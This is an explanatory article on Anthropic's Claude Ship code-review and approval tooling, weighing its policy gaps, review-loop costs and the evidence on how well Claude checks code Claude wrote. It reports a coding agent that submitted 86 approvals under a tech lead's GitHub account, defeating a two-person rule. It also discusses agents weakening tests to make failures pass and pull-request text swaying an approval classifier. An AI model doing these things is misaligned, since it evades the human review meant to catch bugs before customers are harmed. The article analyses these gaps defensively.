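Some gaps don't show up in either set of rules. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-written article, summarizes a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead at the financial startup Bashi AI. While merges there needed a second person's approval, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's GitHub account gave to engineers' pull requests. For 71 of the 263 merges that needed an approval (27%), the only approval was one of these. GitHub recorded all 86 approvals as Manji's own, and Manji kept no record of which decisions were personal and which were delegated.

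This is one startup, but the same thing could happen at the shop. If a developer's Claude Code session can use her GitHub account, it may be able to approve a colleague's change in her name. Claude Approvals would presumably count that approval as a person's. According to Pipeline Mag, GitHub prevents this for its own Copilot agent but not for other agents that use a person's login. The remedy is to give agents their own accounts and no access to the protection settings. GitHub's records can't reveal the problem, so the audit should also include asking developers whether their agents ever approve anything.

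PR Steward can also push a fix after a colleague has approved the pull request, so the colleague may never see it. The team can prevent this with a GitHub setting that cancels approvals when someone pushes new code. Colleagues would then have to approve again after each fix, so it makes sense to let PR Steward finish before asking them to review.

### The permissive starter policy

A team can also open several gaps at once by copying Anthropic's permissive starter policy, mentioned earlier. It is the first policy in Anthropic's setup instructions and the one Mawer objects to most strongly. The policy is based on the idea that "one is enough" once Code Review passes, and the author counts as that one person.

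Suppose the shop used this policy for all its code, with a GitHub rule that requires one approval. A change to the refund code could merge like this:

1. A developer opens the pull request and automatically fills the only seat.
2. Code Review passes.
3. Claude posts an approving review, which GitHub counts as the approval it requires.
4. CI passes, and the developer merges.

The shop has required every check it could, yet no second person has seen the new refund code. The policy prevents Claude from approving code that nothing has reviewed, but Code Review's result determines both how many people the change needs and whether Claude may approve it. If Code Review misses a bug, the change also goes without review by a second person.

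This explains why, in Mawer's test of the policy, almost every change to agents' instructions, dependencies or CI could have merged without a colleague seeing it. Someone else would have been involved only if a review failed. The test covers a single repository and doesn't show how many of those changes would have caused harm.

A team can do a similar check on its own history. On the default branch, this command lists the last three months of changes to files of this kind:

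```
git log --first-parent --oneline --since="3 months ago" -- \
  .github CLAUDE.md AGENTS.md .mcp.json requirements.txt
```

For each change, the team notes who approved it at the time and who would have had to approve it under the proposed policy. If a colleague asked for a correction to a change that would need only its author's approval under that policy, the policy is too lenient for that file.

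### Which files always need a person

A short list of files needs a person regardless of the policy's rules. Mawer quotes Anthropic's warning about all the others: "Don't rely on other files being protected."

| File | What it controls | Always needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Policy files and `.claude/classifiers/` | Who must approve, and the questions Claude answers about a change | Yes |
| `REVIEW.md` in the top folder | How Claude reviews code | Yes |
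| `CODEOWNERS` | Who is responsible for which files | Yes |
| `.gitmodules` and submodule pointers | Which other repositories the project includes, and in which version | Yes |
| `.gitattributes` | How Git handles particular files | Yes |
| Symlinks | Which other file or folder a shortcut leads to | Yes |
| `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` | What coding agents should do in the project | No |
| `.mcp.json` | Which outside tools and data Claude Code can connect to | No |
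| `.github/` | How CI builds and tests changes, among other things | No, apart from a `CODEOWNERS` file kept there |

Even "Yes" doesn't guarantee that a second person reads the change, because the person involved may be its author. The team needs a code owner rule in GitHub to get a second reader for any of these files.

The unprotected files matter because a mistake in one can affect every later change. Suppose a developer, tired of slow tests, edits a file in `.github/` so that CI runs only the tests for folders that a pull request touches. CI passes, and the edit seems to work. A month later, a colleague changes `cart_total`, which is in a different folder from the delivery code, so the delivery test doesn't run and CI passes.

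A change to `CLAUDE.md` can cause the same kind of trouble. If someone shortening the shop's file removes the instruction never to loosen a test, PR Steward may start fixing failures by weakening tests. The list is inconsistent here, since Code Review reads both `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md` but only a change to `REVIEW.md` always needs a person. `/ship` is more consistent and commits neither file.

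The shop's own policy has a small gap of this kind because its rule for help pages covers everything in `docs`. If that folder contains a `CLAUDE.md` with instructions for writing help pages, Claude can approve changes to its own instructions.

A dependency list such as `requirements.txt` isn't on the protected list either. Changing one version number there can bring in thousands of lines of outside code, though the diff shows only one changed line.

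### Letting classifiers add people but never remove them

Mawer proposes that policies allow classifiers to add reviewers but never to remove them. If a model misclassifies a change as affecting logins and calls in the security team, the team loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly labels a change as routine, a serious bug may reach customers without anyone having read the change.

The rule goes further than Anthropic's advice. For important paths only, Anthropic recommends a rule that doesn't rely on a classifier, because text in a pull request can influence a classifier's answer.

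Mawer would let Claude approve only narrow, low-risk paths, under rules that use facts about the change. Somebody other than the author would read changes to code, dependencies, CI and agents' instructions. The shop could apply that advice with two rules:

```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude can approve help pages."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
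    advisory: [claude/code_review]

  - purpose: "A colleague reads anything that runs or instructs agents."
    paths:
      - "src/**"
      - "requirements.txt"
      - ".github/**"
      - "**/CLAUDE.md"
      - "**/AGENTS.md"
      - ".mcp.json"
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The second rule replaces the shop's earlier rules for the program and for billing. The payments team still has to approve billing changes if CODEOWNERS and the branch rules require it. A `CLAUDE.md` inside `docs` now matches both rules, so the stricter one applies and Claude can't approve changes to that file.

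The shop could then add a classifier that flags any change that could alter what a customer pays, and require a colleague to review those changes. That would catch a wrong delivery price on a help page. If the classifier missed the error, the change could merge without anyone but its author seeing it, just as it could have without the classifier.

For any rule that uses a classifier, the team can ask whether it would accept the result if the classifier were always wrong. The shop has already decided to accept help pages that only their author has read, so it can safely make Claude's approval of those pages depend on Code Review. It hasn't decided that about refunds, so a colleague should still review those changes even when Code Review passes.

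The drawback of Mawer's rule is that a developer who corrects a typo in a code comment still has to wait for a colleague. In the invented trial log from earlier, 30 of 200 changes waited for a review that the reviewers thought unnecessary. At five minutes each, those reviews would take two and a half hours over four weeks, not counting the time developers spent waiting.

Anthropic's developers don't follow the rule, because the Claude Code team's classifier can mark a change as needing no human reviewer. Mawer concedes that the argument for this has merit and that the team's numbers support it. From June to September, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by over 40%.

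Those figures don't isolate the effect of removing reviewers, because the team also relies on the automated checks described earlier. The total number of reverts may even have risen. If a team goes from 100 merges with a 10% revert rate to 200 merges with a 6% rate, it reverts 12 changes instead of 10. Most teams also have less practice running such a system than the people who build it, so they have good reason to start with Mawer's rule and relax it later if their own records support that.

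### The case for approving routine changes automatically

Mawer isn't against automatic approval, and agrees that typo fixes shouldn't need a person to approve them. Comparing Claude to a careful colleague can be misleading, because many colleagues aren't careful.

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories. It found that 62% of approvals contained no words, and that reviewers had requested changes on about one merged pull request in 23. The blogger Vivian Voss cites a 2024 academic study which found that, across five large projects, reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment.

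A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, particularly if the change is small and correct. Reviewsaur found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the code, but that is fewer than one for every 150 pull requests in the study. The company also sells a tool that quizzes people on changes before they approve them, so it has a reason to make reviewers look careless. Even so, requiring a person's approval guarantees less than many teams suppose.

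Some companies have concluded that certain approvals add nothing. Benjamin Stark of Ona, which sells software agents, describes two weeks of tracking pull requests that the human reviewer only approved. Most were small changes that passed their tests and didn't touch infrastructure or sensitive areas. Ona based its automatic approval policy on that pattern, and doesn't let engineers classify their own changes as low-risk.

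Ona was encouraged that its engineers accepted 88% of the agent's comments. That figure is a weak reason to let an agent approve changes, because it measures whether the agent's comments were right, while an approval depends on the agent having missed nothing. The two weeks of tracking are better evidence, since they show where people had found nothing to add.

The messaging company Customer.io went further and let AI approve pull requests. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 such approvals, and a drop in merge time from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. If one approval in 167 had caused an incident, the chance of seeing none in 500 would be about 5%, so the true rate for changes like these is probably below one in 167. The result is weak evidence about riskier changes, and a bug can annoy customers for months without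 anyone recording an incident.

*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of a suitable change, a correction to its documentation. A page wrongly implied that customers could use an administrator's key to retrieve certain usage data. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another of the company's agents, whether anyone was fixing the page, and the agent opened a pull request. Code Review found nothing that should block it, a documentation reviewer approved it, and the correction merged that evening.

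The other half of the argument is that people can spend the time they save on changes that need human review. Dave North writes in *Review is the bottleneck now* (2026) that an engineer with a coding agent can open as many as ten pull requests in a day, so merging now depends almost entirely on how fast colleagues can read them. Wang says the Claude Code team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts or incidents.

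Large changes could use the extra attention. Reviewsaur found that reviewers gave pull requests of more than 1,000 lines about a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones. In the shop's trial, letting Claude approve 60 help pages would have saved five hours. If the shop merged 20 billing changes in the same four weeks, its developers could spend 15 more minutes reviewing each one. But they could also spend the five hours writing more code, which would give their colleagues more to review. For the billing changes to benefit, the shop has to set that time aside for reviewing them.

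## How well Claude checks code that Claude wrote

Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The warning is easy to overlook because it is in the text attached to the first illustration in Anthropic's launch announcement. In *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, a report for the technology site ITPro, Kobie (2026) put the warning in the headline.

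Every reviewer misses bugs, and the warning doesn't give Claude's miss rate. That rate matters more when Claude also wrote the code, as it did for about 90% of Claude Code. By July 2026, Claude Tag, which people can instruct from Slack, was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). If the team's risk classifier doesn't require human approval, a change can merge without a human reading it.

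### What Anthropic's March figures measure

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it reported that the share of its pull requests with substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. It didn't define "substantive" or say how many pull requests it counted, which periods it compared or who wrote the comments. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* takes the 16% to mean comments from human reviewers. On that reading, Anthropic compared reviews by people alone with reviews by people and a program designed to comment.

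Adding any reviewer, good or bad, should produce more comments, and one that complained about every PR would bring the share of PRs with comments to 100%. The accuracy of the comments therefore matters. Anthropic reported that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

Even together, these figures leave out the bugs Claude missed. Suppose 100 pull requests at the shop contain 50 bugs, and Claude reports 20 of them and nothing else. Developers would have no reason to mark a finding as incorrect, yet 30 bugs would remain. Recall is the share of bugs that a reviewer finds, and here it is 40%. Anthropic's March figures don't include recall, which is hard to measure because somebody has to find the missed bugs first.

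Anthropic's examples show that Claude can find bugs that people overlook. One PR changed a single line in a production service and looked like the kind that colleagues approve quickly. Code Review flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it on their own. When developers were reworking encryption in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Code Review found an older bug in nearby code that silently wiped the stored encryption keys at every sync. A person reading only the diff would have had little reason to look there.

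Anthropic chose those examples. ITPro mentions a less flattering one from the month before the launch, when security researchers found critical flaws in Claude Code itself. Anthropic had been using Code Review internally for months when it launched, but the flaws may have been older than that, so they don't prove that Code Review missed them.

Customers haven't supplied rates either. On Anthropic's product page, Bhatt of TELUS describes "numerous cases" in which Code Review caught a real problem before a human reviewer reached the pull request. That saves time, but TELUS still keeps a person involved, and the human reviewer might have caught the same problem later.

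### How the Claude Code team checks a change

The Claude Code team's figures for June to September 2026, mentioned earlier, are closer to what a customer wants to know. Merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share reverted fell by more than 40%. Several kinds of check could have contributed to these results. The table below lists the stages Wang describes, and its last column shows what each might catch in the invented shop.

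| Stage | What happens | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the PR | Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context. | A delivery threshold still in dollars |
| Required CI | Automated checks test the program on several platforms and package it. | A checkout page that crashes only on Windows |
| Code review | Claude's agents look for bugs and vote on each finding. | An email that shows cents as dollars |
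| Security review | Claude looks for security problems in a separate pass. | A link that opens another customer's receipt |
| Approval | A classifier asks for no person, one person or two. | A refund rule that contradicts the shop's terms |
| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest main version with the change applied. | A new gift-wrapping page that expects dollars |
| Internal use | Anthropic's employees try the change before other users get it. | A confusing button |
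| Gradual release | Users who chose the newest version get the change before those on the stable version. | A crash that affects one customer in a thousand |

The team saves most of its reviewers' time at the approval stage. According to paddo, a person must always approve changes to certain paths, including billing, CI files and the program that updates Claude Code on users' computers. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team also tracks how many human approvals and comments each PR gets and how long it waits for a person, to see whether the process saves time.

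After a merge, the author and a colleague on call watch for problems. New features sit behind flags, switches that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. If something breaks, the team can switch off the flag, revert the change or "fix forward" by merging a correction.

A team that can roll back code quickly can tolerate more missed bugs, but only where the rollback undoes the damage. Anthropic can switch off a new menu in Claude Code if it confuses people, but if the shop refunds 400 customers twice, reverting the code won't bring the money back. A team that copies the Claude Code team's light approval rules should therefore consider how much harm a bug in each part of its program could do before someone switched it off.

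### Why AI review can't take all the credit

In its description of Code Review, Anthropic mentions the fall in reverts but calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process". The figures compare the team with itself a few months earlier, and any of the other layers could have improved in that time. Newer models may also have written better code.

Splitting work into smaller pull requests could produce the same figures without any improvement in the code. Suppose the team merges 100 pull requests in June and reverts 10. In September it does the same amount of work with the same number of mistakes, but its agents split the work into 200 PRs. If the team again reverts 10, merged PRs have doubled and the reverted share has halved from 10% to 5%. Whether this happened on the Claude Code team is unknown, but percentages alone can't rule it out.

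A revert rate also misses many of the things that can go wrong with a change:

| What happens to a bad change | How it affects the revert rate |
|---|---|
| The author merges a correction | It doesn't count |
| Someone switches off the flag | It doesn't count unless someone also reverts the code |
| Nobody notices the bug | It doesn't count |
| The bug comes to light in November | It isn't in a figure published on October 15 |
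| The bug costs customers thousands of dollars | It counts once, the same as a typo |

The first two rows matter particularly for this team because it has worked to make corrections and flags quick to use. If developers switch off broken features they would once have reverted, the revert rate falls even though just as many features break. The team therefore also tracks incidents, but the 40% refers only to reverts.

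Review is also meant to help colleagues understand the code, which neither measure assesses. According to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. If this causes problems, they would appear later, perhaps when Claude can't fix a bug and no developer knows that part of the program.

In the spot checks suggested earlier for the shop, a colleague reads some of the changes Claude approved. A team would learn more from these checks if it picked the changes at random, because it could then use the serious bugs colleagues found to estimate roughly how many Claude missed in the rest.

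### Reviews that keep going

The team limited the number of review rounds because the overnight pull request had gone through more than fifty. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

This can happen even when everything works as intended, because each fix is new code that the next review can criticize. paddo, who had no limit, saw the same thing on a large pull request that handled refunds. Each round found more refund bugs. Many were real, but some may have come from the previous round's fixes.

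A Claude Ship customer could create a similar loop by having Code Review run after every push and PR Steward act on its comments. At the $10 a review assumed earlier, fifty rounds would cost $500, plus the cost of the fixes. Reviewing each PR only once avoids the loop. A developer can also comment `@claude stop` after the third round and reconsider the design, since a change that still produces serious bugs by then may need a simpler approach.

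The TrueNAS bug shows that reviewing older code isn't always a waste, but it uses tokens and attention that the team's reviewer needs for the new code. InfoQ's summary also mentions, without naming it, a control that the team says it doesn't yet have. Anyone who copies the process should check the team's own account to find out what it is.

The team's method for improving its reviewer is also worth copying. paddo reports that the team turns every past incident into a test case, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the new version scores higher on those cases. This stops a change that merely sounds sensible from making reviews worse. But the test contains only bugs that somebody noticed. If Claude keeps missing some kind of bug and nobody else reads the changes, that kind of bug enters the test only after it has caused an incident.

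### The argument that Claude shares its own blind spots

paddo's main objection to the process is that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. The team's agents vote on findings, but "votes from the same model are not independent", so adding more of them may achieve less than it seems to.

Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and each reviewer misses a fifth of them. If the misses were random, a second reviewer would catch most of what the first one missed. But if 100 of the bugs are of a kind that Claude never notices, more Claude reviewers would soon find nearly all of the other 900 but none of those 100.

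| Reviewers | Bugs missed if misses are random | Bugs missed if Claude never notices 100 of them |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude | 200 | 200 |
| Two Claudes | 40 | 111 |
| Five Claudes | Fewer than 1 | 100 |
| One Claude and a different model | 40 | 40 |

In the table's last column, adding one reviewer that uses a different model helps more than adding four more Claude reviewers. The table assumes that the other model's misses are independent of Claude's. Models from different companies probably share some weaknesses, so the real benefit would be smaller.

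Voting doesn't catch bugs that every agent missed, because the agents vote only on problems that one of them has reported. It can filter out false alarms, but it can also discard a report of a real bug if the voters share a misunderstanding.

paddo offers a benchmark as evidence that models have blind spots. It replays real changes from a large production repository and grades each model's code with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same user-facing instruction at each of four effort levels. On another change, every company's models failed.

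These are only a few cases, and they test how models write code. A model that always forgets something when writing code might still notice the omission when reviewing it. Showing that Claude can't see its own mistakes would require examining the ones its reviews miss.

### What a second model found after Claude's review

paddo's log does this on a small scale. After Claude reviews a change, a second tool reviews the same diff: OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini. Claude then checks each of its findings against the code and discards the ones that look wrong. Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, paddo collected 597 reports from second models, of which 51 covered a change that Claude had already reviewed.

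| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Second reviews of changes that Claude had reviewed | 51 |
| Reviews that found at least one bug Claude confirmed | 45 |
| Reviews that found a serious bug | 29 |
| Serious bugs found | 44 |
| Changes that contained those serious bugs | About 10 |

The bugs were the kind an approval policy is supposed to stop. One change counted a refund twice if the payment service Stripe took too long to respond, and Codex and Grok found this bug separately. Another let one user read other users' files by disguising the slashes in a file's address.

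The figure of 29 of 51 is a share of reviews, so it doesn't show what share of changes Claude wrongly passed. Some changes were reviewed many times, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug were of the refund PR. Without that PR, 17 of at most 39 reviews found a serious bug, which is still at least 43%. The result therefore doesn't depend on that one PR, though it is based on only a handful of changes by one developer.

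paddo lists other weaknesses and calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark". The Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and higher effort might have found more. Some commits arrived between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only a sample of them. Claude also decided which findings were real, so its mistakes could have pushed the totals either way.

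The log's largest gap is the lack of a second Claude review for comparison. A reviewer doesn't find the same bugs each time, so another pass by Claude might have caught some of these. The log also has no count of the bugs Claude would have found in changes that Codex or Grok had passed. It therefore shows that one Claude review can miss serious bugs and that another model can find some of them, but not that the other model found them because it wasn't Claude.

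A team could test that directly:

1. Pick 50 changes in which Claude found nothing serious, and allow no new commits during the test.
2. Review each one again with Claude, at the same effort.
3. Review each one with another company's model.
4. Mix the findings together and have a developer judge them without knowing their source.

If Claude's second pass finds 10 serious bugs and a different model finds 12, most of the benefit comes from reviewing the code twice. The different model is worth paying for if it finds 12 and Claude finds only 2. Developers also have to spend time checking the findings, because about a quarter of the second models' findings in paddo's log were wrong.

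### What a fresh context can fix

The Claude Code team's main safeguard against an agent approving its own reasoning is to have another agent review the change without seeing that reasoning. As Claude writes a change, its assumptions build up in the conversation. If Claude decided early on that only the receipt page uses `cart_total`, it may check only that page. An agent that sees only the diff and the repository has to find out for itself where the shop uses the function, and may discover that `delivery.py` uses it too.

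Using a new agent helps with mistakes that come from the conversation, but it can't be expected to remove those that come from the model's training, because the new agent has the same training.

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) cites some evidence that a separate check helps. In Anthropic's internal tests, task success rose by up to 10 percentage points when a separate grader compared Claude's work with a rubric, a written list of requirements. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. However, the tasks involved generating structured files, and 10 points was the best result. The grader also knew from the rubric what to look for, whereas a code reviewer often has to work that out.

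Repeating a check later may also help. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026) describes having an agent write an evidence file that lists the inputs behind a decision and the agent's reasons. CI can easily check that the file exists and that the inputs haven't changed, though it can't evaluate the reasons. If the inputs have changed, the check fails until the agent reconsiders the decision.

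At the shop, such a file might support the claim that orders of $60 or more get free delivery. Its inputs would include `cart_total` and `delivery.py`. When the developer switched `cart_total` to cents, CI would fail and send an agent back to the delivery rule, even though delivery appeared nowhere in the diff. Other agents can also reread old reasons when nothing has changed. nikomatsakis expects them to find things the first agent overlooked, partly because models improve and their answers vary from run to run.

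That expectation and paddo's benchmark, in which models failed the same way every time, can both be right because some misses are random and others are systematic. Running Claude again helps catch random misses, but systematic ones require a newer model, a different one or a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

### What tests can catch

Tests are the strongest reply to the blind-spot argument because a program's answer is either right or wrong. But someone still has to choose what to test. Osmani points out that code can pass its unit tests, which check small pieces separately, while the whole feature is broken. This happens when neither the agent nor the test accounts for the full task. In the shop, the delivery test passed because its stand-in for `cart_total` always returned 60.

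Osmani recommends three kinds of test that are harder to fool:

- An end-to-end test uses the program as a customer would, by filling a cart, checking out and reading the final price.
- A property test states something that must always be true and tries thousands of generated inputs to disprove it.
- A differential test gives the old and new versions the same inputs and reports any difference.

A property test for the delivery rule could look like this:

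```python
@given(integers(min_value=0, max_value=1_000_000))
def test_free_delivery_starts_at_60_dollars(cents):
    order = order_costing(cents)
    assert delivery_is_free(order) == (cents >= 6000)
```

The first line makes a test library generate many order values, up to $10,000. The last line requires delivery to be free for orders of 6,000 cents ($60) or more and not for smaller ones. With the developer's bug, the library would soon try a smaller order, such as $12, that got free delivery, and the test would fail. The test can catch the bug because it builds a real order instead of using the old stand-in.

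Osmani argues for property tests on the grounds that the generated inputs don't have the same bias as the agent that wrote the code. But the property itself can have that bias. If Claude wrongly believes that free delivery starts at $6, it may write `cents >= 600` in both the program and the test, and no number of inputs will reveal the mistake. A person should therefore read the line that states the rule, which takes seconds.

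A differential test would be even simpler for the switch to cents. The old and new versions of the shop should charge the same for delivery on every order, so the first small order that ships free only in the new version would expose the bug. The same test would be less useful when the shop raises its threshold from $50 to $60, because some delivery charges should change. The team would have to list the differences it expected and could get that list wrong.

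### What human reviewers miss

How much Claude's misses matter depends mostly on how they compare with those of the person whose approval it replaces. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study by the software company SmartBear of 2,500 reviews at the networking company Cisco. Reviewers caught far fewer defects once they had read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, or when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. The study predates AI coding agents, and Cortex sells software to engineering teams, but the limits are plausible. If a developer's agent opens ten pull requests of 300 lines in a day, a colleague would need six hours to read them at 500 lines an hour.

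Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that experienced engineers used to read code faster than junior ones wrote it. Now that agents write the code, a fair test would compare Claude with a human colleague who has twenty other PRs waiting.

Human reviews also vary with mood and relationships. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026), who has managed software teams, calls review "subjective work presented with the illusion of objectivity" and says that team conflict is most likely to show up in code review. Claude doesn't get tired or hold a grudge against the author. In *Claude Code for Code Reviews at Scale*, akashtalole argues that Claude's main benefit is that every PR gets at least a basic review, even when the team is busy.

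But a consistent reviewer can miss the same problem every time. If Claude never checks how refunds are rounded, the same mistake can get through on every refund change until somebody outside the process notices, whereas in a team of human reviewers, one person may check what another doesn't. A person is therefore more useful checking for things Claude is likely to miss than repeating its work. Anthropic's training course suggests that people judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

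With the shop's new $60 threshold, for example, Claude can confirm that the program charges for delivery on a $55 order. But if a manager promised customers free delivery on orders of $50 or more until Christmas, and nobody wrote that down in the repository, no AI reviewer can find the mistake by reading the code, though a colleague who remembers the promise would catch it.

The shop can find out how often this happens by counting in its trial log the corrections that colleagues requested on pull requests where Claude found nothing.

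## How the press and developers received the launch

Most of the coverage appeared within three days of the launch, before any reporter could have watched a team use Claude Ship for long. The articles largely restate Anthropic's announcement, differing in their headlines and a few outside comments. Some contain mistakes that could mislead a team deciding whether to adopt the service.

### Relief for a backlog, or AI on both sides of a review

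Several outlets treated Claude Ship as help for teams with too many pull requests to read. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) opens with a pull request that spends hours waiting for a reviewer, a fixed test or a final approval. On DevOps.com, Smith wrote that coding agents had "solved one problem and created another", and that Anthropic wanted to move the constraint. "Move" is apt, because a team that no longer waits for approvals may have to wait for someone to trace an incident. Hale's *Good news for AI coders* (2026), in TechRadar, was the most positive of these articles.

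At SiliconANGLE, Wheatley also wrote about the backlog and quoted Holger Mueller of Constellation Research. Mueller thinks Anthropic is right to go beyond writing code, because "AI-generated code increasingly needs AI-operated DevOps" (DevOps is the work of testing, releasing and running software). But Mueller calls this a huge challenge because companies release software in so many different ways, and expects to learn what works from early adopters who are "brave enough to try".

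Other outlets paid more attention to who checks whose work. Pogorelec's headline for Help Net Security put AI "on both sides of code review", though the article mostly follows the announcement. Anthropic's example of the corrected documentation page, described earlier, fits the headline because the change also passed Claude Approvals. But a person approved it too, so the example doesn't show how Claude's approval works on its own.

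*Claude Ship : Anthropic veut confier la revue de code aux agents IA* (2026), from the French site LeMagIT, points out that people are no longer always involved, that other companies are moving in the same direction, and that businesses may not be ready to follow. ITPro led with Anthropic's warning about missed bugs.

新智元, a Chinese AI news outlet, drew the sharpest contrast with March in the title of its article, *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026), which means roughly "Claude can approve code by itself! Eight months ago that was a human's job". The article compares `/ship` to a hired driver who takes the car as far as the garage but doesn't decide whether the door opens. It ends by pointing out, as most of the coverage did not, that developers who let Claude approve changes now have to answer for those approvals as well as for their own code.

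新智元 also describes a bug from Anthropic's demonstration. An overloaded server can send a `Retry-After` value, which specifies how long a program should wait before trying again. The value can be a number of seconds, such as `120`, or a date, such as `Wed, 25 Nov 2026 08:00:00 GMT`. The code in the demonstration handled only seconds. If it received a date, the conversion failed, the wait dropped to zero and the program sent request after request, which could bring the server down.

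Code Review found the bug by following the value through related files. PR Steward then added tests and code to read dates, and the checks passed. 新智元 thinks AI finds this kind of bug easily because all the evidence is in the code. It expects Claude to do worse in large, old systems, where avoiding a failure may depend on knowledge that experienced developers never wrote down.

The article also describes the pull request template that Anthropic's own teams use, in which the author explains how they tested the change, what the risks are and how to undo it. These answers help human reviewers, though a reassuring one could also sway a classifier.

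### Where the coverage and the documentation disagree

Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help developers ship code faster* (2026) is accurate, but it contains the most misleading sentence in the coverage. The story is a short list of facts. Reuters describes PR Steward in one item and writes in the next that "the tool" is designed not to approve or merge changes on its own. It then reports that Claude Approvals can approve routine changes if the team's rules allow it. Someone who reads the whole list can work out that "the tool" is PR Steward.

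The Indian newspaper *Deccan Chronicle* used the sentence about "the tool" as the subheading of its version of the Reuters story. Directly below a headline about Claude Ship, the sentence appears to describe the whole service. A manager who read only the headline and subheading would conclude that Claude can't approve changes, although approval is the main feature the launch added.

Reuters also reported that Claude Approvals sends riskier changes to a person, but it does so only if the team writes a rule requiring it. Under the permissive starter policy described earlier, a change to the refund code could merge without a colleague seeing it.

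Some headlines left out the team's policy. Hale wrote that Claude Ship could review pull requests and ship fixes "all on its own". In a subheading, Kobie described tools that let Anthropic's agents "automatically approve changes". Anthropic was more careful in its own summary, writing that Claude approves the pull requests "that a team's policy allows". Claude Approvals doesn't approve anything without a policy file.

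However, a team can easily meet the condition by copying the permissive starter policy. So the headlines exaggerate what Claude does by default more than what it can do after a hasty setup.

The table lists some smaller discrepancies.

| What the coverage reported | What Anthropic says |
|---|---|
| Claude Ship can "ship" fixes by itself (Hale) | PR Steward pushes fixes to the pull request's branch but doesn't merge them. |
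| Teams write their policies in natural language (Wheatley) | The policy is a YAML file. Only the classifiers' questions are in plain language. |
| The rise in useful review comments from 16% to 54% belongs with the Claude Code team's summer results (新智元) | Anthropic published those figures in March, and they cover pull requests across the company. |

新智元 suggests that the team reverted fewer changes because it caught more problems in review. The figures for problems caught and changes reverted come from different periods and different sets of pull requests, so they can't show that one caused the other.

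### What developers said

The warmest praise from named developers comes from people with ties to Anthropic. 新智元 quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying he uses Claude Ship all day and can no longer imagine shipping code without it. Cherny says that Opus 4.5, a Claude model released about a year earlier, already wrote all of his code, but his pull requests weren't getting merged any faster. On Anthropic's developer blog, Osmani calls handing over the follow-up work "more productive and enjoyable" because it means fewer interruptions.

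These accounts are believable, but they come from people close to the product. Cherny's team also has many safeguards besides Claude to catch what it misses. A developer at a company without those safeguards might like the speed just as much but find the bugs later.

Independent developers writing under a name or handle have been more critical. Mawer objected to the starter policy, and paddo had already published the log of serious bugs that other models found after Claude's review. Both accept much of what Anthropic is trying to do.

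Many of the other reactions are anonymous. 新智元 quotes a Reddit user who complained that teams wanted someone else to check Claude's code because they didn't trust Claude to check itself, and Anthropic's solution was to have Claude check itself. This fairly describes a policy that lets Claude approve code it wrote, but not one that has Claude review everything and leaves approval to a colleague.

GYIBB's *Claude Ship Review (2026)*, a machine-generated summary of comments from several sites, gives the service 3.3 out of 10. The score is very unreliable because it comes from only 17 comments, 14 of them from Hacker News, and some may not be about Claude Ship. The percentages work out to two positive comments, nine neutral and six negative. GYIBB labels its own confidence low.

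The arguments in the comments are more useful than the score:

- One commenter considers a bot that reads review comments and pushes fixes "trivial for any engineering team" to build. Some teams had indeed built one, but a team that builds its own also has to maintain it and filter out false alarms.
- The same commenter thinks an agent should do this work before anyone opens a pull request. The Claude Code team does run tests and a first review at that stage. It can't deal in advance with a colleague's comment, or with a conflict that appears two days later.
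- Another commenter had built a similar system by hand and was coming to the view that AI should merge only simple changes. That is close to Mawer's position.
- A highly rated comment on the forum Lemmy warns that AI-driven development looks good at first and that the costs appear "three months later". Anthropic's figures for June to September cover too short a period to settle this.

One commenter planned to propose Claude Ship at work because their team writes its code with OpenAI's models and Claude would be a separate reviewer. This setup answers part of the Reddit user's complaint, but it won't help the many customers who choose Claude Ship because they already write their code with Claude.

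### The objection that Anthropic sells both the bug and the fix

The complaint about incentives predates Claude Ship. When Anthropic launched Code Review in March, a Hacker News user asked whether its business model was to "deliver me buggy code and then charge me to fix it". Another user asked, "Why didn't the AI write the correct code in the first place?" Sawers (2026) collected these and similar reactions in *Anthropic launches AI code review agents that scan pull requests for bugs*, an article for the software company Tessl.

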